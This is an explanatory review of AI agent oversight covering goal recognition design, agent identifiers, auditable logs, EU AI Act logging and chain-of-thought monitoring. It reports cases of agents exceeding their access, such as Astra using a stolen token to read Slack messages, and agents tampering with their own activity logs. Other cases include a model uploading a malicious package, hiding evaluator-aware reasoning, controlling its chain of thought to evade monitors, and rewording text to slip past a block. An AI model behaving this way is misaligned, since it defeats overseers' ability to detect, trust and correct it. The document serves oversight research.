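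Kulkarni and colleagues also consider a robot locked in a cage. Its behaviour is completely explicable because it can't move, but it will never achieve its goals. A designer who cared only about clarity would choose the cage. Keren and colleagues avoid this by refusing to lengthen any shortest route, and Kulkarni and colleagues avoid it by taking the robot's effort into account. The second approach permits more changes, but someone has to decide how many extra steps the robot should take to make its behaviour clearer.

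Explicable behaviour matches what an observer expects, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a goal. A passenger who walks straight up the terminal could be heading for either set of gates. Legible planning has the agent choose a route that makes its goal clear. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) argues that the agent must work out how its plan will look to an observer whose beliefs about the agent may be wrong. An overseer can't count on such help from an agent trying to hide its goal, but a barrier works without the agent's cooperation.

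Knowing the goal does not guarantee a good result. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which someone asks a robot to water plants beneath heat lamps. Both know the goal, but the person expects the robot to use a watering can. The robot uses a hose instead, the lamps shatter and the greenhouse catches fire.

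Sikes and colleagues count the facts that differ between the final state the person expected and the one the robot produces. If the person expected only "plants watered" and the result is "plants watered, lamps broken, greenhouse on fire", the difference is 2. Because the designer may not know either plan in advance, the method calculates the largest and smallest possible differences and looks for the smallest redesign that brings both below chosen limits. In the greenhouse, this could mean removing the hose or covering the lamps.

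### An experiment with people

The methods described so far mostly assume that agents plan well. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) replaces this assumption with a model of how the agents actually behave.

They first simulate many grids and train a neural network to predict the wcd from the layout. A second program then uses the network to estimate which change to the layout would help most, makes that change and repeats. It can unblock squares as well as block them, and in a simulated kitchen it can move the ingredients and equipment. On a 6 × 6 grid, it matched the result of an exhaustive search in about 0.2 seconds, while the search took about 2 seconds. On a 13 × 13 grid, neither the exhaustive search nor Keren and colleagues' faster one finished any problem within an hour.

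To find out how people move, the researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play navigation games on 6 × 6 grids. They trained a model on about 70,000 decisions by 160 workers and tested it on 20 others. The model predicted 84% of the test group's moves, compared with 71% for a model that assumed people take the shortest path. Some of that gap may come from ties, where a person took a different but equally short route.

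Workers then navigated 30 grids in one of four versions: the original layouts, layouts from a simpler search, layouts designed for people who take shortest paths, and layouts designed using the learned model. The researchers compared the moves of workers who had different goals on the same grid, and these moves generally overlapped least in the layouts designed with the learned model. Those layouts also made it easier for a program to infer a worker's goal from the first part of the route, although the paper presents this accuracy only in a chart. The main text gives 200 workers for each of the two experiments, while the appendix gives 200 as the total.

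This is useful evidence that redesign can work on real people, who don't behave as a planner assumes. But the grids had only 36 squares, and the program could make as many as 20 changes to each. The layouts were also designed with the learned model of behaviour, and the program that inferred the workers' goals relied on the same model, which may have favoured those layouts.

Kasumba and colleagues' version of the wcd also gives a weaker guarantee. It compares only the one route that the model predicts for each goal, whereas the original measure covers every shortest route. If the model predicted that passengers in the airport would turn immediately, the terminal's wcd would be 0 even without a barrier, but the goal of a passenger who walked straight up would still be unidentifiable for four steps.

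### Agents that break the assumptions

Allowing small detours can make a redesign useless. In their 2019 paper, Keren and colleagues calculate that if passengers may take up to two steps more than necessary, the wcd rises to 6 and the single barrier no longer reduces it. A passenger bound for the international gates can step left, walk up four squares and step back to the right, reaching (0,4) after six steps. Both destinations are then two steps away, so either is still possible within the limit of eight. Keren and colleagues find that three barriers would bring the wcd back to 0.

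An observer who still assumed that everyone takes the shortest route would treat the passenger's first step to the left as proof of a domestic flight, and would be worse off than one who admitted to not knowing.

The wcd takes account of every route within the limit, so the same calculation covers a passenger who wanders and one who sets out to deceive. But the guarantee depends on knowing how much extra effort an agent will make, and an agent with a strong reason to hide its goal may make more than the designer allowed for. Keren and colleagues focus on agents whose behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone is trying to recognise their goals.

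*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) describes earlier work on route planning that found that an agent within a certain distance of its goal does best to stop misleading the observer and go straight there. An overseer who needs time to intervene may therefore learn the goal too late.

Goals outside the observer's list are a harder problem. The wcd guarantees that, after a certain number of steps, at most one listed goal will fit an optimal agent's behaviour, but not that the agent is pursuing that goal. Suppose the airport has its barrier, and a passenger wants to reach an unlisted storeroom at (−2,2). Every shortest route to the storeroom is also the beginning of a shortest route to the domestic gates. From the first step until the passenger stops at the storeroom, the observer will be wrongly certain that the passenger is heading for the domestic gates.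 If the designer had listed the storeroom, the wcd with the barrier would have been 4 instead of 0.

Sometimes the agent's behaviour will show that the list of possible goals is incomplete. If an observer assumes that passengers take the shortest route, a passenger who walked left as far as (−3,0) could not be heading for either destination. An overseer should treat this as a warning and not pick the nearest listed goal.

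People can also redesign environments to hide goals. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes a measure for choosing environments that keep goals private for longer, which could be useful against a hostile observer. It therefore matters who controls the environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the concern that, as AI agents shape the environments they work in, they will develop efficient signals and shorthand that people find harder to read.

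### Language-model agents

No published work appears to apply goal recognition design itself to language-model agents. The method may not transfer well, because Keren and colleagues work with a fixed set of actions whose effects and costs are known. An agent that can write and run code has an enormous number of ways to do the same thing, and it is unclear what would count as its shortest route. Its training may also have produced habits that don't serve any single goal, and inferring a learned policy from behaviour is a broader problem than working out which of two destinations an agent is heading for.

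Some related work restricts what these agents can do. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) infers the goal of a task and uses it to decide which tools to offer a language-model agent, asking for clarification if the goal is ambiguous. This resembles removing actions from a grid, but the purpose is to keep the agent from reliably carrying out the wrong task, not to test what the agent is trying to achieve.

Language models can also act as the observer. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well they infer goals in standard planning problems. The failures it identifies include overconfidence when the models have seen only a few actions, and mistakes even when they have seen most of them. A clearer environment may help only a little if an automated overseer misreads it.

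The idea could still help developers design tests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the travel agent booking a weekend in York is looking for the cheapest suitable hotel or the one that pays the highest commission. If the same hotel is both, the agent's choice doesn't reveal which goal it has, however complete the log. The developer should design the test so that the two goals lead to different hotels. Even then, an agent might choose the more expensive hotel, which pays the higher commission, because it misread the dates or thought the traveller wanted a better room.

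*How to design environments for understanding model motives*, a post based on building more than 20 test environments, recommends ruling out such confusion by giving instructions with only one clear meaning. But contrary to goal recognition design, it also recommends situations in which the agent's behaviour has several plausible explanations, or none, so that the cases are challenging to investigate.

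Revealing a harmful goal also conflicts with preventing the agent from acting on it. Keren and colleagues' method keeps every goal as easy to reach as before. If a developer instead removes the agent's access to commission-paying hotels, the agent can't book one for the wrong reason, but an agent that wants to will behave just like one that doesn't. Blocking access is probably better when the agent is spending a customer's money. Allowing it makes more sense in a simulation, where a bad booking costs nothing and shows the developer what to fix.

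Even a well-designed grid may leave important questions about a language-model agent unanswered. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compared an agent's moves with the best possible ones in grids of varying size and difficulty, then examined the model's internal states. The agent had a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's, and its actions broadly fitted that map. The paper concluded that behavioural tests need to be combined with internal examination to establish how an agent represents and pursues its objectives.

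## Identifying agents and recording what they do

When an agent working for a real customer causes harm, investigators need to know that an agent was involved, which one it was and what it did. Chan and colleagues propose that agents carry identifiers in their dealings with others, and that the companies around the agents keep activity logs.

### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output. The simplest kind shows only that an AI agent was involved. A more specific identifier points to one running copy of an agent, so a bank can distinguish the agent that opened an account from thousands of others that use the same model.

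The form of an agent's identifier depends on the output. When an agent sends a web request to a hotel's booking system, the identifier could be an extra line in the header sent with it. In an image, it could be a watermark, although a determined user may find this easy to remove. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers matter most for significant actions, such as purchases or requests for large amounts of computing power. The designer also has to decide who can see the identifier. For a payment, this might include the bank, the recipient and any other agents in the transaction.

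Anyone can type a plain header, so it is weak evidence of an agent's identity. Unique identifiers may therefore need cryptographic methods like those that let one computer prove to another which software it is running.

An identifier can lead to an agent card, a file of information about the agent. The card could include safety test results and past incidents for the underlying model, along with the tools, permissions and goal of this particular copy. Chan and colleagues suggest listing both the goal the user gave the agent and the goal it appears to pursue. An observer may get the second wrong, as in the airport examples. The card could also name the user, the developers and the compute provider (the company that supplies the hardware).

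Suppose several people report an agent that is running a financial scam. If its transactions carry an identifier, a regulator can look up the agent's card, find the deployer and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. The card could also show whether a person or another agent started this one, which matters because shutting down an agent may leave any agents it created running. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created another.

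### Activity logs

An activity log for the agent booking a weekend in York could record its searches, the pages they returned, its reasoning and anything it saved to memory. The deployer can log the whole task, but the hotel's log may show something the deployer's doesn't, such as a booking that failed after the agent sent it. An investigator can find such differences by comparing the two logs.

Companies may need to keep logs long after an agent has stopped, because harms such as bias in hiring can take years to emerge. In the meantime, the user may have started a new agent with the old one's memory, so investigators may need to join the two logs and treat the agents as one.

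Customers often don't want their activity logged. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies offered business customers a service without logging, while still checking for abuse in real time. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours, which is long enough to look into a complaint the next day but far too short to investigate a pattern in hiring decisions.

### Agents that users run themselves

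Identifiers and logs are easiest to introduce when a deployer runs the agent, because the deployer already handles the agent's inputs and outputs. A user can avoid the deployer by downloading a model and running it on their own hardware or a rented server. Someone could also assemble an agent from several companies' systems, none of which looks significant enough by itself to justify monitoring.

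Chan and colleagues suggest that compute providers could help with large deployments, which are noticeable because they use a lot of hardware. The provider could ask the customer for proof that the agents have identifiers and logs. But the provider would have no reason to notice a single agent, and no provider is involved if the agent runs on the user's own laptop.

Tools and online services can also require agents to identify themselves. For example, a bank could refuse requests from any agent without a trusted identifier, including one running on a laptop. But the agent might get around this by using the bank's website as a person would. Tests that distinguish people from software may stop working as agents improve, and an agent could present a forged or stolen identity document.

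Chan and colleagues expect that many users will still accept the conditions, because services built for agents are more convenient than websites built for people. This seems plausible for someone booking a hotel room. A fraudster has a much stronger reason to put up with the less convenient websites, so these measures would probably give regulators a better view of ordinary use than of deliberate misuse.

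### What an auditor needs from a log

Chan and colleagues describe what companies might record, from brief summaries to every action, but do not say how much is enough. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements a log must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion.

In one example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have.

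| Requirement | The auditor's question | What the log needs in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The email's text and recipient, and the records the agent read |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Any earlier attempts, blocks, retries and approvals |
| Checkable rules | Did the agent break a rule? | Every fact needed to apply the rule |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The chain from the email tool back to whoever set the task |
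| Trustworthy evidence | Is the log reliable? | Protection against later changes |

A log that lists every action can still be nearly useless if it leaves out the details. If an entry shows only that the agent queried a database, the auditor won't know what it asked for or what it received. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately what share of the relevant actions the log includes and how much of the necessary detail it keeps. A log that lists all 50 relevant actions but keeps only one of the five necessary fields for each would score 100% on the first measure and 20% on the second.

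Even full details of each completed action may not be enough. In the email case, an automatic check blocked the first email the agent tried to send. The agent changed the text and tried again, and a person approved the second version. A list of completed actions would show only that the agent read some records and sent an email.

The list would look the same if the agent had written an acceptable email the first time. It would also look the same whether the agent had responded to the block by removing the confidential details or by rewording them to get past the check. If the agent had reworded them, the auditor would want to know which drafts the approver saw. An approver who saw both could have noticed that the details were still there, but one who saw only the second might have had no reason for suspicion.

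A log with no approval in it is also ambiguous, because nobody may have approved the email or the log may not record approvals. Lang and colleagues' installation example has the same problem, since a blank log made a hidden failure look like no attempt. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but they consider the problem unsolved.

Responsibility is harder to attribute when agents delegate. Suppose agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. If the log records only B's call, an investigator may hold B's developer responsible for a decision made by A or by the add-on. Agent cards could supply some of the missing connections. If the harm arose from several agents influencing one another, there may be no single chain of events to trace, and the investigator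 will need to map which agents' outputs affected which actions.

### How one missing field can defeat a rule

Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". A check has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell.

Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule, and let L be the set of fields that the log contains about the relevant steps. The rule is decidable only if

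F ⊆ L

meaning that every field in F is also in L. If one necessary field is missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable. The number of entries makes no difference. A company could log the time, recipient and full text of a million emails and still be unable to check whether anyone approved them.

Omitting one field from a log can make several rules impossible to check. If three of a company's five rules involve approval, a log without approvals can be used to determine whether an agent followed at most two of them. Adding the field could make all five checkable, but only for future runs. Past approvals can't be recovered if they weren't recorded and left no trace elsewhere.

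The proof is very short because Nian and colleagues define a decidable rule as one for which the log contains every necessary field. This definition is slightly too strict. Suppose a rule requires approval for any email containing customer data. If the logged text contains no customer data, the email complied whether or not anyone approved it. But without a record of approvals, the auditor still couldn't tell whether emails that did contain customer data complied, and the rule exists for those emails.

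A more serious limit is that many important rules aren't this simple. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. Deciding whether an email broke this rule requires judging what the recipient already knew and could work out. The complaint about the email agent could well involve a rule like this. If so, a log that met all five requirements would give the auditor the evidence, but the auditor would still have to judge whether the agent broke the rule.

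A company should therefore write its rules before it designs its log, then check that the log has the fields each rule needs.

### Detecting changes to a log

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has altered the log. Nian and colleagues rate a log's protection against tampering from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries undetected. At level 1, the system doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

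A hash function turns any text into a short code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on both that entry and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its code is the last two digits of 7 × the previous code + the entry. Suppose the entries are 12, 30 and 45, and the starting code is 0.

| Entry | Original code | Code after someone changes 30 to 31 |
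|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 30, later 31 | 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, so 14 | 7 × 12 + 31 = 115, so 15 |
| 45 | 7 × 14 + 45 = 143, so 43 | 7 × 15 + 45 = 150, so 50 |

The change alters every later code, so an auditor who wrote down the final code, 43, will know that the log has changed, even without a copy of the original.

In this toy version, a forger could restore the final code to 43 by also changing 45 to 38. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with them. But a forger who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later codes, producing a consistent chain that, in this example, ends in 50. To detect this, someone else must have kept the original 43, or the log must carry digital signatures that the forger can't produce. A company that holds the signing key for its own log can rewrite the log and sign it again, so it would also need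 to send the latest code regularly to an outsider.

Hash chains and signatures can't expose an entry that was false from the start, like the bill-paying agent's "details confirmed by phone", because they protect false entries as well as true ones. Nian and colleagues similarly point out that signing a log afterwards can reveal later changes but can't show that nobody altered the log before it was signed.

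Checking whether an entry is true requires other evidence, such as the approval system's own record or the email provider's log. It also helps if the log is written by the software that carries out the agent's actions rather than by the agent itself, though this software can record only what passes through it. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on with a command that downloads code from the web and immediately runs it. They warn that such code runs outside any protected record. Another add-on told the agent to edit a file that influences its behaviour in future sessions, which could change what the agent does without anyone noticing.

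### Evidence that better logs are feasible

Nian and colleagues support their argument with tests of three tools, all of which they developed themselves.

Agent Audit, a program that scans code for security flaws, reported 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce logs that an auditor can trust.

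This evidence is indirect, because the scan didn't test whether anyone could reconstruct what an agent had done. The 617 findings also may not all be real flaws. Only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence category. When the researchers scanned OpenClaw with a later version of the tool, automatic sorting dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices. The proportion of false alarms in the six projects may be quite different. Nian and colleagues call the scan a lower bound, which is reasonable only if most of the findings are real.

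The second tool, Aegis, sits between an agent and its tools. It checks each action before it happens, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the median delay adds less than 1% to the response time.

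These results make it hard to argue that good logs would slow agents down too much. They exclude the time a person needs to review an action that Aegis holds, which would be far longer. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. At that rate, a job that took 200 actions would trigger two or three false alarms, which could add to approval fatigue. Aegis records which agent carried out an action but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

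The third tool is meant to recover information about who wrote what when the logs are gone. For example, several agents may write parts of a report, which someone then pastes into an email without any record of authorship. The method slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can use the resulting patterns to find where one agent's text ends and another's begins. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent.

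*Auditable Agents* reports that when every agent identifier was removed, the method's attribution score was only 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. The paper doesn't define this score. If it is simple accuracy, random guessing among four to six agents would do about as well, although the other methods' much lower scores suggest a stricter measure.

Someone has to set up the secret patterns before the agents start writing, so the method doesn't work on agents without them. It can suggest which agent wrote the confidential sentence in an email, but not whether anyone approved it. The researchers also haven't tested it against someone trying to destroy the patterns.

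Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any system. They also don't say what score would be good enough on each requirement. For now, they propose that developers publish an "Auditability Card" that explains how a system meets each requirement and what happens if logs are missing. In their own card for Aegis, they state that the system has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

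### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The requirement would therefore normally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not one that books hotels.

The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it goes on the market, and to monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who checked the result.

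For other high-risk systems, the article sets out the purposes of the logs but not the fields they need, and it does not require tamper-evident records. A hiring agent's log might therefore serve those purposes but lack the field needed to check a particular rule. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or breakdowns in oversight, which such logs can miss. In the email agent's case, for example, the block and the approval explain more than the final message does.

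The Act also requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an employer with a hiring agent, even if another company runs the agent. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control. An employer whose agent runs on a vendor's servers may control very few of its logs.

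The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws may change it. Six months of logs would be enough to investigate the complaint about the email but probably not to detect a bias that takes years to emerge, so an employer that uses an agent for hiring may need to keep its logs longer.

Article 12 and the EU AI Act's *Article 26* do not apply to these systems yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it, as the National Law Review reports. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in technical standards and in national arrangements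 for assessing and supervising AI systems.

### Privacy and concentration of power

If an agent handles someone's everyday affairs, its log is largely a record of that person's life. The York booking alone shows where the traveller slept, how much they spent and perhaps whom they were with. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could use such logs for unjustified surveillance. Agents may be easier to watch than people because much of their activity passes through a few companies. Asking compute providers to monitor their customers would add to this risk, since a few providers dominate the market.

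Identifiers could also give some companies too much power. If banks and hotels accepted only agents from certified deployers, people would face pressure to use those deployers, even ones that logged far too much or offered agents that worked badly in the user's language.

Protecting privacy can make an audit harder. If the company deletes the text of the agent's emails to protect its customers, an auditor can no longer check what the emails disclosed. The company could instead keep a field showing whether each email contained customer data, but the auditor would then have to trust the program that filled it in. It could also encrypt each stored email and put only the email's hash in the log. In a dispute, the company could release the email, and the auditor could check it against the hash. Nian and colleagues mention redaction, restricted access and similar cryptographic methods, but say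 they haven't established which would preserve enough detail for an audit.

Chan and colleagues suggest limiting who can see the data. A government that wants to know how widely people use agents in finance needs only totals. An investigator who needs one person's records might have to show a compelling reason and perhaps get approval from an independent adjudicator. Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide how others may use the data. But these limits work only while the company or government holding the data respects them, because it still has everything it collected.

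Collecting less information gives stronger protection but makes some harms impossible to investigate. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount collected to depend on the risk. The US futures regulator already does something similar by collecting identifying information about traders whose positions exceed a certain size. Regulators could also require identifiers only when agents use dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens, or require them for business use but not personal use.

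Chan and colleagues propose limiting the power of large deployers by offering free, open-source identifiers that people could add to agents they run themselves. They cite Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates for secure websites. Such a scheme would make it easier for honest users to identify their agents, but fraudsters could use it too. A Let's Encrypt certificate shows that someone controls a web address, not that they are trustworthy, and a free agent identifier might have the same limitation. It could still help a regulator link several frauds to the same agent.

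Another possibility is to let people use agents without identifiers but have courts consider the missing identifier when they decide who is liable for harm. This would preserve more choice than a ban, though it would do little to deter someone the court can't find.

Chan and colleagues suggest using voluntary standards to learn where these measures are useful, and don't recommend introducing all of them immediately. The case for detailed logs seems strongest for agents that make decisions about other people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money, because those people can't inspect the agent themselves. For a weekend in York, the traveller could keep the full log and the deployer could keep only enough to identify the agent.

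## Monitoring actions and reasoning while agents work

A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's activity during a run or soon afterwards and flags problems, ideally while someone can still intervene. A log helps investigators after a complaint, but by then the agent has already acted, for example by sending an email. Companies increasingly use AI systems as monitors because agents produce far more text than people can read.

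### One event from capture to response

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated coding task in which a user asked Astra, the company's most capable released model, to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra looked in the settings of a running service, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages as if it were that service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed it to take the token.

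OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring system the company now uses in training and testing, so readers can work out how a real monitor would process the same event.

The monitor first has to receive a record of what Astra did. OpenAI's earlier monitoring left out some training runs and other work with tools, so it could have missed the event. An agent may also interfere with the record. According to The Indian Express, investigators of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that about one in five of the OpenAI agents involved had tried to tamper with their own activity records.

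Small programs called activation classifiers then look for signs of trouble in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which read Astra's commands, any available reasoning, and the events before and after. These investigators should notice that Astra took a credential when the user had asked for a diagnosis.

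The system also needs a threshold for human review. OpenAI's monitor rated the token case 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and none at level 4. The monitor also rated about 7,400 tasks (13.62%) at levels 1 or 2, which cover milder faults such as overstating success. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 1 would therefore give reviewers more than 200 times as many cases.

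OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't.

METR, an AI safety research organisation, has identified several ways this process can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade detection. A human reviewer may also wrongly clear it. Chetan Arora, a software and cybersecurity specialist at Monash University, told The Indian Express that many organisations never specify what their agents may do. If an organisation hasn't specified whether an agent investigating notifications may use stored tokens, the monitor has no rule for judging that use.

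### When to check, and how much to read at once

OpenAI's two half-hour limits allow up to an hour between the system detecting a problem and someone pausing the agent. An agent that acts every five seconds could take another 720 actions in that time. The delay may not matter if staff can reverse those actions, but they can't reverse actions such as reading private messages or publishing data. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) mentions a Meta agent that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it.

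The alternative is to check each action before it happens, as Nian and colleagues' Aegis does. METR describes a version in which another AI system checks the actions. Checking first can prevent the harm, but it delays every action, possibly by many seconds if a language model has to read the context. The monitor must also judge the action without seeing its result. OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents checked actions afterwards, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version might eventually check them beforehand.

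Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) questioned companies' reliance on reading models' reasoning because "detection is not prevention". The objection is strongest when monitors check irreversible actions after they happen. It is weaker when a monitor can block an action or when developers use what they detect to retrain the agent. A company could reasonably check payments, deletions and publications before they go through and review most other actions later.

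A monitor that checks one action at a time will miss some problems, even if it is fast. Arora discusses an OpenAI agent assigned to summarise public data on Australian medical spending. When the Medicare website blocked one route, the agent tried another. Each request might look ordinary on its own, but the second looks much worse in light of the refusal. Arora also warns about agents that gradually gain access to more tools until they can do far more than anyone approved, without any single step looking dramatic.

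A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can find these patterns, but it has more to read and may find them too late. As a compromise that requires less reading, the monitor could receive each action with a running list of refusals and new permissions. Detecting a plan spread across several agents would still require monitoring them as a group.

### Actions, reasoning and activations

OpenAI has tested how much a monitor gains from seeing an agent's reasoning. Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, performs a task, and a copy of Sol acts as the monitor, answering a question about what the agent did. All monitors see the inputs. One also sees the agent's actions and outputs, another sees only the agent's chain of thought besides the inputs, and a third sees everything.

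Most of the tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan and colleagues. In some, researchers add a hint to the task, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the agent's answer. In others, the monitor has to identify steps the agent took, such as using a particular theorem in a proof, or detect whether the agent cheated on a coding problem.

OpenAI scores the monitors with a measure called g-mean², which combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor catches, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears. The square of the geometric mean of two numbers is their product, so

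g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it catches every real case but clears no innocent ones. One that catches 90% of real cases and clears 99% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891.

On average, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought generally helped. OpenAI shows the averages in a chart but does not give the numbers.

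Monitoring an agent's actions is often enough to catch obviously destructive behaviour, such as deleting a customer's files. It is much less useful when an agent deliberately does badly on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the agent couldn't solve the problem or chose not to. Reading the agent's reasoning may reveal which happened.

But reasoning can also mislead. When the researchers changed the wording in one set of health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a more serious case in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.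 A monitor that read only the model's reasoning might have believed this, without the results of its actions to check it against.

A chain of thought can be useful even if it is an incomplete account of the model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to detect dangerous behaviour. If an agent leaves out half its calculations but writes that it will trick the user into handing over a password, a monitor can still detect the planned deception.

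*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that models may write out their reasoning because they need to or because they tend to. Someone multiplying two six-digit numbers probably needs paper, while someone adding 7 and 5 may write the sum down out of habit. A monitor can rely more on reasoning that the agent needs to write down, because the agent can't omit it and still do the task.

A model produces activations even when it writes nothing. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic found training cases in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how an evaluator would score its work, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. According to akulakov in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic used activation verbalizers, tools that turn activations into words.

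These second-hand accounts suggest that activations can reveal something the text omits, but they don't show how often the tools are right. A reviewer can read a sentence in a chain of thought, but has to trust a tool to interpret thousands of activation values. OpenAI's comparison of monitors didn't include activations, so it doesn't show how much the company's activation classifiers add.

### Astra's reasoning reveals less

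OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, a monitor that reads only the chain of thought and a monitor that sees everything both do worse with Astra at most lengths. A monitor that sees only actions does better, although in one test this was because Astra hid confidential figures less skilfully than Sol, not because it was less inclined to hide them.

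The decline occurs mainly because Astra writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes little or nothing. The gap mostly closes when both models write more, but Astra's reasoning remains less revealing in a few tests.

Astra may write less because it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it competition mathematics problems to solve without a chain of thought. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 30.9 minutes, while Sol had the same chance on problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

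Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI asked models questions and told them how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In AISI's test, Astra did so 93% of the time and Sol 48%. This is a concern because such a model could leave out whatever a monitor looks for.

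This is a rapid change. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented the lack of control as reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a control rate of only 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. That figure isn't directly comparable with Astra's, since longer reasoning is harder to control, but results at matched lengths show the same trend.

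The change also weakens an earlier defence of OpenAI's monitoring. In the comments on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post by an OpenAI employee, a reader asked how the company had tested its monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The reply was that the models seemed unable to control their reasoning, so the monitor should detect them planning such an attack. Developers can no longer assume that Astra lacks this control.

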